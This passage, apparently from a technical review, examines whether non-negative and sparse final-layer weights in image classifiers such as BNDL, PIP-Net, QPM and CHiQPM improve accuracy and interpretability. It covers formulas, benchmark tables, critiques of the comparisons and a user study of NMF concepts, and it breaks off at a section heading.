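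Wang and colleagues also tested the constraint on dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes whose true factors, such as size and position, are known. They measured the mutual information gap, which is high when each factor has one feature that is far more informative about it than any other. The constraint raised the gap from 0.037 to 0.065. Both values are near the bottom of the scale from 0 to 1, so the features remained heavily mixed. They note that SimCLR's standard image alterations may not suit such drawings.

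### The Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer

Hu and colleagues argue that plain non-negativity often doesn't disentangle complex data well enough, and add further constraints. Their Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer (BNDL) replaces each fixed feature and class weight with a probability distribution over non-negative values. It processes a picture as follows:

1. The network computes its usual penultimate features.
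2. Two small added networks turn these into a scale $\lambda$ and a shape $a$ for each new feature. ReLU keeps the scale non-negative, and softplus keeps the shape positive.
3. The layer draws each feature's value at random from a Weibull distribution with that scale and shape.
4. It draws the class weights from Weibull distributions too. Their scales and shapes are trained parameters that don't depend on the picture.
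5. It multiplies features by weights and adds up the products for each class.

The random draw in steps 3 and 4 uses the formula

$$f = \lambda \bigl(-\ln(1 - \varepsilon)\bigr)^{1/a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The shape controls the amount of noise. With $\lambda = 2$ and $a = 1$, values of 0.5 and 0.9 for $\varepsilon$ give features of 1.39 and 4.61. With $a = 10$, they give 1.93 and 2.17. As $a$ grows without limit, the noise disappears and the layer becomes an ordinary non-negative one. Because the random number enters through a simple formula, training can compute gradients for $\lambda$ and $a$.

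The loss has two parts. The first is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, averaged over the random draws. The second measures how far each Weibull distribution is from a prior chosen in advance, which is a gamma distribution with both parameters set to 1. The prior's density is $e^{-x}$, so small values are more likely than large ones. Hu and colleagues would ideally use gamma distributions throughout, but gradients through random gamma draws are noisy, so they approximate them with Weibull distributions, which have a similar form.

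For this prior, the distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) is

$$\frac{\gamma}{a} - \ln \lambda + \ln a + \lambda\, \Gamma\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{a}\right) - \gamma - 1,$$

where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Hu and colleagues credit the prior with making the weights sparse, but the formula suggests otherwise. It is zero when $\lambda$ and $a$ are both 1, which gives an average value of 1, and it grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The prior therefore resists exact zeros. They must come from the ReLU and its raised threshold for the class weights.

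Hu and colleagues don't say how the layer turns the sums into probabilities, only that the label follows a categorical distribution with parameter $\theta\Phi$, the product of features and weights. They call the layer's outputs "logits" when they describe their uncertainty test, which suggests softmax. If the layer does use softmax, the shares in an explanation still depend on an arbitrary shift, as in any other softmax layer.

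### What the Bayesian layer adds to plain non-negativity

On CIFAR-100, Hu and colleagues compared BNDL with an ordinary ResNet-18 and with a version of BNDL that keeps the features and weights non-negative but doesn't model them as distributions. SEPIN values are again multiplied by 100.

| Last layer | Accuracy | Nonzero weights | SEPIN: top feature | Top 10 | Top 100 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
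| Ordinary | 74.62% | 97% | 3.17 | 2.40 | 1.79 | 1.21 |
| Plain non-negative | 76.73% | 23% | 3.21 | 2.95 | 1.87 | 1.23 |
| BNDL | 79.82% | 12% | 3.91 | 3.43 | 2.77 | 1.69 |

Plain non-negativity accounts for most of the sparsity and for 2.1 of the 5.2 points of accuracy gained with BNDL, but most of the improvement in disentanglement, measured by SEPIN, comes from what BNDL adds to the constraint. The constraint alone raised the top feature's score by 0.04, compared with 0.74 for BNDL, and the average over all features by 0.02, compared with 0.48. Only the top ten features improved substantially, by about half of BNDL's gain.

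Hu and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to the probabilistic model and the gamma prior, but BNDL also adds a threshold and extra layers in front of the class weights. The extra layers alone could help, since adding a projector raised the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' ordinary network by 2.3 points. Random noise during training is also known to reduce overfitting. The comparison doesn't include a BNDL-like layer with signed weights, which would show how much of the gain depends on non-negativity.

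The SEPIN figures also need some caution, because at least one of them is wrong. For BM, another method in the comparison, the table lists 1.17 for the top 100 features and 1.28 for the top 1,000, but an average of the highest values can't rise when lower ones are added.

The baseline may be weak as well. In the same study, a ResNet-18 with MC Dropout reached 78.12% on CIFAR-100, 3.5 points above the ordinary ResNet-18 and 1.4 above the plain non-negative one. MC Dropout switches off random units during training and testing. Hu and colleagues took other methods' results from earlier papers where they could, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. Still, if dropout helps this much, the gain from plain non-negativity may come from a general reduction in overfitting that other techniques would also provide.

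BNDL also improved accuracy on ImageNet-1k, by 1.7 points with a ResNet-50 and 1.0 with a vision transformer:

| Network | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: BNDL | ImageNet-1k: ordinary | ImageNet-1k: BNDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (18 for CIFAR-100, 50 for ImageNet-1k) | 74.62% | 79.82% | 75.33% | 77.01% |
| Vision transformer | 84.15% | 85.16% | 80.33% | 81.29% |

The ImageNet comparisons are not evenly matched. Hu and colleagues tested a downloaded, pretrained transformer without changing it, but trained the BNDL version further from the same weights. They trained the BNDL version of ResNet-50 for 200 epochs, and the ordinary ResNet-50 may have had less training if its result comes from an earlier paper. With BNDL, the top feature's SEPIN score on ImageNet-1k rose from 1.50 to 2.59, and the average over all features rose from 0.23 to 0.44. The study has no plain non-negative version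 for ImageNet or for transformers, so these results don't show what the constraint itself contributes on large collections of photographs.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues froze a trained ResNet-50 and trained only the new layer, with a high threshold. With 0.24% of the class weights nonzero, or about five of the 2,048 weights per class, it classified 75.7% of the ImageNet pictures correctly. At equal sparsity, BNDL was generally more accurate than the signed sparse layers of Wong and colleagues. However, BNDL's added networks can recombine the frozen features before the class weights apply. Each of the five features may be a mixture of many original ones, and a person who wants to understand the class has to interpret these mixtures.

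Because BNDL draws its values at random, it can also estimate how certain a prediction is. Hu and colleagues ran the layer 20 times per picture and called a prediction certain if the two leading classes differed significantly. They measured the share of predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. BNDL scored 81.1% on CIFAR-100 and 77.66% on ImageNet-1k with the ResNets, ahead of the other methods. But calling every prediction certain would give a score equal to the accuracy, which is 79.82% and 77.01% here, so the uncertainty estimates add only about one point by this measure.

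The remaining evidence for interpretability is heatmaps. Hu and colleagues used LIME, which finds the parts of a picture that an output depends on, to explain the feature that contributed most to the correct class. In a picture labelled "candle", BNDL's feature depended on parts of the candle, while the ordinary ResNet-50's depended on a cake. With Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, BNDL's heatmap covered a Saint Bernard, while the ordinary network's also covered the person next to it. The team says it chose the LIME pictures at random, which reduces the risk of flattering examples, but it judged the heatmaps itself and knew which network had produced each one. A feature that detects Saint Bernards as a class would also produce a heatmap covering only the dog, so such a heatmap can't show whether the network has learned reusable parts such as ears or fur.

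## Accuracy and feature quality in sparse classifiers that allow only positive evidence

The training experiments compared networks that differed mainly in the non-negativity constraint. Published classifiers that allow only positive evidence in their last layer differ from the classifiers they are compared with in other ways too, including how many features they keep, how many each class may use and how the features are learned. Their benchmark results can show whether a complete design is accurate and what its features respond to. Because of the other differences, a gap of a point or two in accuracy between designs may have little to do with the sign of the weights.

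### Negative weights as a training aid

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a picture by comparing its parts with learned examples called prototypes. The convolutional layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a vector of 128 to 512 numbers. A prototype is a vector of the same length, and each of the 200 species in CUB-2011 has ten of them. If $d$ is the distance between a prototype and the cell closest to it, the prototype's feature is

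$$\log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. The feature is close to zero when nothing in the picture resembles the prototype, and it grows as the distance shrinks. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow got 3.95 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

Training has three stages. In the first, the class weights stay fixed while the earlier layers and the prototypes are trained. Each prototype has a weight of 1 to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. If a prototype of one species also responds to pictures of another, the −0.5 lowers the correct class's score and the loss rises. This pushes each prototype towards patterns that only its own species has. The second stage replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of its class, so that people can look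 at it. The third stage trains only the class weights and penalises the absolute size of those between prototypes and other classes, which pulls them from −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues' penalty is meant to make the final classifier rely less on negative reasoning, which assigns a bird to one species because it doesn't resemble another.

The first stage doesn't need the negative weights of −0.5. Adding 0.5 to all of a prototype's starting weights would make them 1.5 for its own class and 0 for every other class. Softmax gives the same output when all of a feature's weights increase by the same amount, so the stage would go exactly the same way. A prototype that responds to the wrong species would still raise the loss, because it would add to the score of an incorrect class.

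In the third stage each weight can change separately, and a penalty doesn't rule out negative values. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet and counted the positive and negative weights, ignoring those smaller than 0.001 in magnitude. They started the weights for other classes at 0 instead of −0.5, which should have favoured positive evidence. The network trained on CUB still ended up with one negative weight for every four positive ones, or roughly 560 negative and 2,240 positive among the 400,000 weights connecting 2,000 prototypes to 200 classes.

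Whether ProtoPNet is more accurate than an ordinary network depends on the network it is built on. On cropped CUB images, it was 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate than two networks of the older VGG design, but 3.1 points less accurate than a ResNet-34 and 3.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-152. ProtoPNet also adds a prototype layer and extra losses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the class weights.

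### How PIP-Net scores a picture

PIP-Net, which Meike Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the penalty with a strict rule that no class weight may be negative. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, describes the steps:

1. The convolutional layers turn the picture into a grid of cells. Each cell has one value per prototype, which makes 2,048 values with a ResNet-50.
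2. Softmax across the prototypes converts the values in each cell into shares that add up to 1, so the prototypes compete for the cell.
3. Max-pooling keeps each prototype's highest share anywhere in the picture. This is the penultimate feature, and it lies between 0 and 1.
4. The last layer multiplies the features by non-negative class weights, most of them zero, and adds up the products for each class.

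The class scores are purely additive because softmax makes the features positive, the weights are non-negative and there is no bias. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), a paper on explanations for prototype networks, notes that the prototypes with a nonzero weight for a class give its exact score, so an explanation can leave out all the others. The competition between prototypes in step 2 also limits how much an explanation can omit. If one prototype has 0.7 of a cell, no other can have more than 0.3 there.

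PIP-Net first trains its features without class labels. In this phase, the network receives two altered copies of each picture and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. A second loss ensures that every prototype appears in each batch of pictures, because otherwise the network could assign every patch to one prototype. Training adds the class labels after this phase.

The sparsity comes from an unusual scoring rule. During training, each class score $o_c$ passes through $\log(o_c^2 + 1)$ before the softmax that produces the probabilities. The logarithm and the exponential cancel, which leaves

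$$p_c = \frac{o_c^2 + 1}{\sum_j (o_j^2 + 1)}.$$

If the correct class out of 200 has a score of 100 and each of the others has a score of 5, the correct class gets a probability of 66%. Doubling its score to 200 raises the probability to 89%, but removing the small scores of the other classes raises it to 98%. Once the weights for the correct class are large, training therefore raises its probability more by shrinking the weights for the wrong classes, which the non-negativity constraint stops at exactly zero. *PiPViT* (2025), which adapts PIP-Net to retinal images, recommends an exponent higher than 2 to make the classifier more sensitive to strongly active prototypes and less sensitive to weak ones.

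The rule also removes an ambiguity in ordinary softmax layers, where adding the same amount to a feature's weights for every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. Here the shift changes them, because the scores are squared rather than exponentiated. The shares in a PIP-Net explanation therefore reflect what the network learned. The class with the highest sum also has the highest probability, so a user can work with the plain sums and ignore the logarithm.

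Schlinge and colleagues trained PIP-Net, ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on the same ResNet-50. ProtoPool is a relative of ProtoPNet in which classes share prototypes. They used images of birds and cars, NICO (ten kinds of animal against varying backgrounds) and AwA2 (where the network has to recognise 49 visible attributes of animals). The table gives the accuracy, with the number of negative weights per positive weight in brackets.

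| Classifier | CUB | Cars | NICO | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2% (0.25) | 82.6% (0.10) | 90.0% (0.46) | 43.9% (0.95) |
| ProtoPool | 67.3% (0.54) | 83.3% (0.11) | 89.9% (0.04) | 46.3% (0.24) |
| PIP-Net | 74.0% (0) | 85.8% (0) | 91.4% (0) | 62.4% (0) |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four collections, and Schlinge and colleagues reasonably conclude that the strict constraint did not hurt its performance. The result doesn't show that the constraint helped, because PIP-Net also learns its features differently, which they consider a main reason for its success.

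PIP-Net's lead on AwA2 also may not carry over to classifiers with a separate sigmoid output per label, where a ban on negative weights is most restrictive. Each AwA2 picture has many correct labels, which would normally call for such outputs. Schlinge and colleagues avoided the usual loss for them because it tends to produce negative weights for absent labels, and instead used a loss that compares the scores of present and absent labels.

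The experimental set-up affects accuracy more than any of these design differences. Schlinge and colleagues report 74.0% for PIP-Net on CUB, about 8 points below its original result. They attribute the gap mainly to their coarser grid, which has 7 by 7 cells instead of the original 28 by 28.

### Fifty features, five per class

PIP-Net limits the number of features per class but not the total. A second family of classifiers, which began with the SLDD-Model from *Take 5*, limits both. All of them start as an ordinary network, trained with an extra loss that encourages the feature maps to respond to different places in the image. An algorithm then selects 50 of the network's 2,048 features and connects each class to about five of them. Further training adapts the features to these connections.

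The members differ in which weights they allow. The SLDD-Model uses real numbers of either sign. Its successor Q-SENN uses only $-\alpha$, 0 and $\alpha$, so all its nonzero weights have the same size. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, allow only 0 and 1 and give every class exactly five features. They find the connections by solving

$$\max_{s,\,W} \; \sum_{c,k} a_{ck} w_{ck} s_k \;-\; \sum_{k,l} r_{kl} s_k s_l \;+\; \sum_k b_k s_k,$$

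where $s_k$ is 1 if the selection includes feature $k$, and $w_{ck}$ is 1 if class $c$ uses it. The constraints are

$$\sum_k s_k = 50, \qquad \sum_k w_{ck} s_k = 5 \;\text{ for every class } c,$$

and no two classes may have the same five features.

The first term connects classes to features that are typical of them, since $a_{ck}$ is the correlation between the feature's value and class membership over the training pictures. In the second, $r_{kl}$ is high when two features correlate with the same classes, so this term discourages choosing near-duplicates. The third favours features that respond to a small area of the picture. The objective contains products of unknowns, so this is a quadratic program, which gives the method its name (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model). Solving it takes about three and a half hours for CUB and eleven for ImageNet-1k. The solution is close to the best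 one, and accuracy didn't rise when Norrenbrock and colleagues spent three days improving it.

Fifty features allow 2.1 million different sets of five, far more than 200 or 1,000 classes need. Each feature serves 20 of the 200 bird species on average, and 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This sharing makes some comparisons very simple. If two classes have four features in common, the shared contributions cancel and the difference between their scores is

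$$s_A - s_B = f_a - f_b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the features that only one of them has. QPM separates the shiny cowbird from the bronzed cowbird in this way, using a feature that responds to the bronzed cowbird's red eye. A Rottweiler and a Doberman differ only in a feature for the head, and the errors follow from this. When something hides the head, QPM may confuse the two breeds.

Despite its binary weights, QPM isn't purely additive. Before the final training, Norrenbrock and colleagues standardise each feature with a fixed mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, which makes low values negative. If $v_k$ is the value before standardisation and $S_c$ is the set of five features for class $c$, the score is

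$$s_c = \sum_{k \in S_c} \frac{v_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} = \sum_{k \in S_c} \frac{v_k}{\sigma_k} \;-\; \sum_{k \in S_c} \frac{\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

After standardization, a feature with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 contributes −2 when it is absent. The sum of these offsets over a class's features is the same for every picture but differs between classes, so it acts as a class bias, even though Norrenbrock and colleagues list the lack of one among QPM's advantages. The presence of a feature still never counts against a class that uses it.

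### What positive-only weights cost in accuracy

Norrenbrock and colleagues compared these classifiers using a ResNet-50 pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. Figures are averages over three or five runs, and the last two columns refer to CUB. The "sparse layer only" row shows a signed layer fitted with Wong and colleagues' method to features that were not trained further.

| Classifier | Signs of weights | CUB | Cars | ImageNet-1k | Features in total | Features per class |
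|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | both | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Sparse layer only | both | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 809 | 5 |
| PIP-Net | non-negative | 82.0% | 86.5% | – | 731 | 12 |
| SLDD-Model | both | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 50 | 5 |
| Q-SENN | both | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 50 | 5 |
| QPM | non-negative | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 50 | 5 |

Most of the accuracy loss from sparsity disappears when the features can adapt to the new connections. With frozen features, a limit of five per class lowers accuracy on ImageNet-1k by 18 points. QPM has the same limit and far fewer features in total, yet it loses only 1.9 points.

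Q-SENN is the closest signed counterpart to QPM, as it uses the same numbers of features and its nonzero weights also all have the same magnitude. QPM was 0.4 points more accurate on CUB (birds) and 0.3 on cars, but 0.1 less accurate on ImageNet-1k. QPM's accuracy on CUB varied by about 0.3 points between runs, so the two models are about equally accurate. If using negative evidence improved accuracy by several points on these datasets, Q-SENN should have been clearly more accurate.

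However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights' sign, because Q-SENN also selects features with a different algorithm, recomputes the connections between features and classes several times during fine-tuning, has biases and lets the number of features vary between classes. The last difference alone could explain QPM's lead on birds. When Norrenbrock and colleagues let QPM's classes have five features on average instead of exactly five, with a bias to compensate, accuracy on CUB fell from 85.1% to 84.3%. Giving every class the same number of features also prevents one class's features from being a proper subset of another's, a case that is harder to handle without negative weights.

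Results on other networks and image datasets are mixed. On a small Swin vision transformer, the signed SLDD-Model reached 85.3% accuracy on CUB and 89.1% on Cars, compared with 85.0% and 88.7% for QPM. These gaps are no larger than the variation between runs. On an Inception-v3 network, QPM was more accurate by 1.1 percentage points on CUB and 0.6 on Cars.

The signed classifier, Q-SENN, had a larger advantage on TravelingBirds, a version of CUB that pastes each species onto one kind of background in the training pictures and onto random backgrounds in the test pictures, so that a network that relies on the scenery fails. With uncropped pictures, the ordinary ResNet-50 fell to 33.8%, while PIP-Net reached 59.4%, QPM 64.7% and Q-SENN 67.0%. QPM rose to 68.9% when its quadratic program favoured features that respond near the middle of the picture. This gain of 4.2 points from feature selection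 is larger than the 2.3 points that had separated QPM from Q-SENN, so it is again hard to draw conclusions about negative weights.

### Class detectors and shared features

Accuracy doesn't tell us whether a feature describes a part that several classes share or simply responds to one class. Norrenbrock and colleagues measure this with class-independence. For each feature, they subtract its lowest value, add up its activation over all the training pictures and find the class with the largest share of the total. Class-independence is 1 minus this share, averaged over the features:

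$$\tau = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_c \frac{\text{activation of } k \text{ in pictures of class } c}{\text{activation of } k \text{ in all pictures}},$$

where $K$ is the number of features. A perfect class detector scores 0. With 200 equally common classes, a feature that is active to the same degree in 20 of them and silent in the rest scores 95%, and one that responds equally to all classes scores 99.5%.

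A second metric, structural grounding, measures whether classes that look alike to people also have similar weights. The CUB dataset includes how often people noticed each of 312 attributes in the pictures of a species. Norrenbrock and colleagues use these frequencies to find the 25 most similar pairs of species. They sum the cosine similarities between the pairs' class weights and divide by the corresponding sum for the human attributes.

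| Classifier | Class-independence, CUB | Class-independence, Cars | Structural grounding, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 34.0% |
| PIP-Net | 75.6% | 62.9% | 6.7% |
| SLDD-Model | 96.2% | 95.6% | 29.2% |
| Q-SENN | 95.5% | 94.8% | 23.4% |
| QPM | 97.0% | 96.5% | 47.9% |

Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that many of PIP-Net's features detect a class instead of a general concept, so that PIP-Net explains its classes "with themselves". For example, it would explain that a bird is a cardinal because the image contains a cardinal pattern. On CUB, the class that activates a feature most accounts for an average of 24.4% of that feature's activation in PIP-Net, compared with 3.0% in QPM. For some PIP-Net features, a single class accounts for 99% of the activation.

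The criticism that PIP-Net's features are class detectors applies to only some of them. If every feature were a class detector, PIP-Net's class-independence would be close to zero instead of 75.6%. For a rough estimate, suppose PIP-Net had only two kinds of feature, class detectors with 99% of their activation in one class and shared features with 3%, as in QPM. About 22% of the features would then be class detectors on CUB, and a similar calculation gives 35% on Cars. A feature that responds to only one species may also be detecting a genuine part, such as an unusual crest, and class-independence can't distinguish such a feature from a detector of the whole bird.

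PIP-Net's low figures seem to come from having too many features rather than from the non-negative weights. With 731 features and 12 per class, each feature serves only about three species, so it has little need to be general. QPM also has non-negative weights, but each of its features has to serve 20 species, and its class-independence is slightly higher than that of the signed Q-SENN. Class-specific features can also arise with no constraint on the last layer. A newer set of ResNet-50 weights, trained this way on ImageNet, had a class-independence of 92.6%, compared with 99.4% for the older set. A sparse layer using an average of just 1.1 of the newer set's features per class classified 66% of ImageNet pictures correctly.

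High class-independence doesn't make a feature understandable either. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores highest, yet its features mix concepts such as boars and lipstick. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that QPM's features also mix concepts, and suggest that each has one meaning among similar classes and others elsewhere. In their example, which uses only pictures of the two cowbirds, the red-eye feature rises by almost four times its average value when people have marked a red eye. The connection is weaker across all 200 species because the feature also responds to other things in other birds. This would make it useful for comparing cowbirds but misleading as a general detector of red eyes, though this is only one example so far.

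Structural grounding depends partly on the sign of the weights because of how it is defined. Two classes can have a negative similarity, which lowers the total, only if the weights are signed. Non-negative weights don't guarantee a high score, since PIP-Net uses them and scored 6.7%. On ImageNet-1k, Norrenbrock and colleagues had to replace the human attributes with CLIP's similarities between class names. They point out that these similarities are unreliable, with lemon and yawl ranked as more alike than Rottweiler and Doberman. On this version of the metric, QPM scored 34.5%, between Q-SENN's 33.2% and the SLDD-Model's 36.9%.

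### Making the features non-negative as well

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) makes the features non-negative as well as the weights. It applies a ReLU to QPM's standardised features, so a feature counts only if it exceeds its earlier average. With weights of 0 and 1, no bias and no negative features, the class scores are purely additive. The binary weights also prevent arbitrary shifts, because adding a nonzero constant to all of a feature's weights would break the rule of five ones per class.

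QPM had only about 26 pairs of bird species with four features in common, so its simplest comparisons were rare. CHiQPM requires about 100 such pairs, chosen from species that the original network treats as similar.

The other addition is a loss that prevents a side effect of the sharing. When two species have most of their features in common, the shared ones cancel in the comparison and receive almost no training signal. In one small example, the feature that separated the correct class from its closest rival had a gradient roughly 4,000 times as large as the shared ones. Training then pushes that feature to respond to anything typical of the species, which would turn a red-eye feature into a cowbird detector. The new loss, called the feature grounding loss, spreads the signal over all the features of the correct class $y$:

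$$L_{\text{feat}} = -\frac{\text{mean}_{k \in S_y} f_k - \text{mean}_{k \notin S_y} f_k}{\max_k f_k}.$$

It is lowest when the five features of the correct class are strongly active and the other 45 are silent.

CHiQPM reached 85.3% accuracy on CUB, 91.9% on Cars and 75.3% on ImageNet-1k. Its ImageNet-1k accuracy is 1.1 points above QPM's and 0.8 below that of the ordinary ResNet-50. However, the final training lasted 70 epochs instead of QPM's 40, which may account for some of the gain. Structural grounding on CUB rose from 47.9% to 75.0%. Two sets of five features that have four in common have a similarity of 0.8, so the highest possible score is a little above 80%. The design partly explains the increase, because the program forces similar classes to share features, but it computes similarity from the network and not from the human attributes used in the test.

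Together, two of the paper's experiments on CUB come close to isolating the effect of the ReLU. Feature alignment is the largest rise in a feature's value associated with the presence of any one human-labeled attribute, divided by the feature's average value.

| Version of CHiQPM | Accuracy | Feature alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Without ReLU or grounding loss | 84.8% | 1.9 |
| With ReLU only | 85.3% | 3.0 |
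| With both | 85.3% | 3.8 |

Making the features non-negative added 0.5 points of accuracy, which is not much more than the usual variation between runs. It also raised the alignment with human attributes by more than the grounding loss did. Some of that rise is probably arithmetic, because cutting off low values shrinks a feature's average, and the same response to a red eye is then a larger multiple of that average. The ReLU also makes the features sparse, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a smooth non-negative function such as softplus would do as well.

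Class-independence fell from 96.7% without the two additions to 94.1% with them. The lower value may be better here, even though it looks like a step towards class detectors. A feature that responded only to its 20 assigned species, and equally to each, would score 95%. QPM's 97.0% is higher because its features remain slightly active in pictures of species that don't use them. This background activity doesn't affect the explanations of those species, but it makes it harder to tell whether a feature is present. CHiQPM's features are easier to divide into active and inactive. Norrenbrock and colleagues fit two bell curves to each feature's values and measure how little the curves overlap, which gives 99.9% for CHiQPM and 96.0% for QPM on CUB.

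The clear zero makes possible a new kind of explanation, in which CHiQPM orders the five features of the predicted class from strongest to weakest and each additional feature narrows the list of candidates. In a photograph of a bronzed cowbird whose red eye is barely visible, the strongest features indicate a black bird, but nothing separates the cowbird from other black species. The classifier can then return the whole group instead of choosing one species. Norrenbrock and colleagues calibrate the point at which it stops so that the returned set contains the correct class with a chosen frequency. For a frequency of 88% on CUB, the sets contain 1.22 species on average, compared with 1.16 for a standard method that ignores the explanation. The gap is much larger at 95%, where the sets average 9.05 species, compared with 2.41 for the standard method.

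### The dispute over negative reasoning

Norrenbrock and colleagues write that Q-SENN's use of negative reasoning for some classes "significantly hinders interpretability". Their example comes from its predecessor, the SLDD-Model, which repeatedly describes an ImageNet class with one positive weight and one extremely negative weight. The negative weight marks a feature the class must not contain, so a user looking at a picture of the class sees nothing that corresponds to it. Q-SENN can't give a feature such an extreme weight, so the example counts less against Q-SENN. Their judgement is also about what people find easy to interpret, which the benchmark measures above don't test.

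In 2021, Gurmail Singh and Kin-Choong Yow introduced NP-ProtoPNet, the negative-positive prototypical part network, which keeps the negative connections that ProtoPNet tries to remove. An image's resemblance to one class's prototypes therefore counts against the other classes. They tested the network on chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, patients with pneumonia and healthy people, and reported accuracy on a par with the best networks that offer no explanation. Ruling out alternatives is a familiar part of diagnosis, and a person can follow that reasoning when there are only three classes.

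The number of negative terms in each class's score grows with the number of classes. With ten prototypes per class, as in ProtoPNet, a classifier for three conditions has 10 positive and 20 negative terms in each score. For 200 bird species, each score would have 10 positive and 1,990 negative terms, so an explanation that listed only the prototypes in favour would leave out almost all of the calculation.

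Negative weights of this kind may add less than they seem to. If a prototype has the same negative weight for every class but its own, as in the first stage of ProtoPNet's training, the softmax shift removes all these negative weights, so they can't explain any advantage in accuracy. Only negative weights that differ between classes can make a pattern count more against one rival class than another, and replacing these with positive weights may take many more nonzero weights.

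QPM describes a limit of its own design, which does not allow negative weights. In its hypothetical example, every bird species has a black beak except one, whose beak can be any other colour. A single negative weight on a black-beak feature would describe the exception. Without negative weights, QPM might connect the feature to all the other species, and each would use one of its five feature slots on something that nearly every bird has. The network could also learn a feature for beaks that are not black, but it would serve only one species, and QPM tries to avoid such class-specific features.

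Norrenbrock and colleagues infer from QPM's results that the datasets they tested don't require negative weights, and the near tie with Q-SENN supports this inference. Saralajew and colleagues reached 87.8% on CUB by counting absent patterns as evidence, which is higher than any figure for QPM or PIP-Net, but they used a different classifier and training procedure. A direct test would let QPM's quadratic program choose weights of −1, 0 or 1, with the same 50 features, five connections per class and fine-tuning. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest adding negative assignments as future work and expect some datasets would then need fewer connections.

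## Tests with people: user studies and expert review

Only experiments with people can show whether the non-negativity constraint makes a classifier easier to understand, because automatic scores such as SEPIN and class-independence don't measure human understanding. A direct test would compare two final layers trained on the same features, one with non-negative weights and one with weights of either sign, matched for accuracy and number of features per class. Two groups of people would each see explanations from a different layer and try to predict what their classifier does with new images. Each of the experiments below instead compares non-negative features with other kinds of feature, varies the sparsity, or asks people to judge a complete classifier.

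### Matching picture regions to concepts

The nearest evidence comes from Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. Their method explains a network that has already been through ordinary training. For a ResNet-50, it takes the last feature maps of many pictures of one class and treats each cell as a row of a matrix $V$ with 2,048 columns. It then approximates this matrix with non-negative factors:

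$$V \approx SP, \qquad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0.$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept, a pattern of activity across the 2,048 maps, and $S$ records how strongly each concept appears in each cell. After these maps, the network only averages them and takes a weighted sum, so concept $j$'s weight for class $c$ is $\sum_k P_{jk} w_{ck}$. The constraint applies only to the features. The class weights $w_{ck}$ come from an ordinary network and can be negative, so a concept can still lower a class score.

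Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and with k-means clustering, which assigns every cell to one of a few average patterns. These are essentially the three methods that Lee and Seung tried on faces. Only PCA uses negative numbers. Clustering satisfies the non-negativity constraint here because an average of non-negative values is non-negative and each assignment is 0 or 1.

The researchers recruited 157 participants through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to one of nine combinations of three methods and three classifiers, with about 17 people per group. In each of 15 test trials, participants saw a picture with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts from the same class matched that region. Five example pictures illustrated each concept. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below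 that.

| Classifier and pictures | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

People matched NMF concepts more accurately than PCA concepts with all three classifiers (p < 0.001 for each). NMF's advantage over clustering was significant only with Inception-v3. With the two ResNets, NMF and clustering, which are both non-negative, did far better than PCA, as one would expect if negative numbers make concepts harder to recognise. But with Inception-v3, clustering was not significantly better than PCA (p = 0.75), so non-negative concepts are not always easier to recognise.

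PCA also differs from NMF in ways unrelated to sign. It requires orthogonal directions and measures every value from the average instead of from zero. The display also put PCA at a disadvantage. The example pictures for each concept were those with the highest scores, so participants never saw what a strongly negative score looks like, which is half of a PCA direction's meaning. Showing both ends of each direction, as SemanticLens does for units that take either sign, would be fairer.

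Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar these descriptions were. On the bird pictures, the descriptions were more similar for NMF concepts than for PCA concepts (0.70 against 0.59, where 1 means identical). On ImageNet the differences were smaller and not significant. So people could recognise an NMF concept more often without clearly agreeing on a name for it.

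Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. With the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the PCA group was 78.3% confident on average and the NMF group 77.7%, although the PCA group gave half as many correct answers. The two groups also rated the explanations almost equally satisfying and complete, so a study that only asked people whether they liked an explanation would have missed the difference in accuracy.

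These results concern only whether people recognise a feature. Participants saw no weights or class scores, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a sum is easier to follow without subtraction.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

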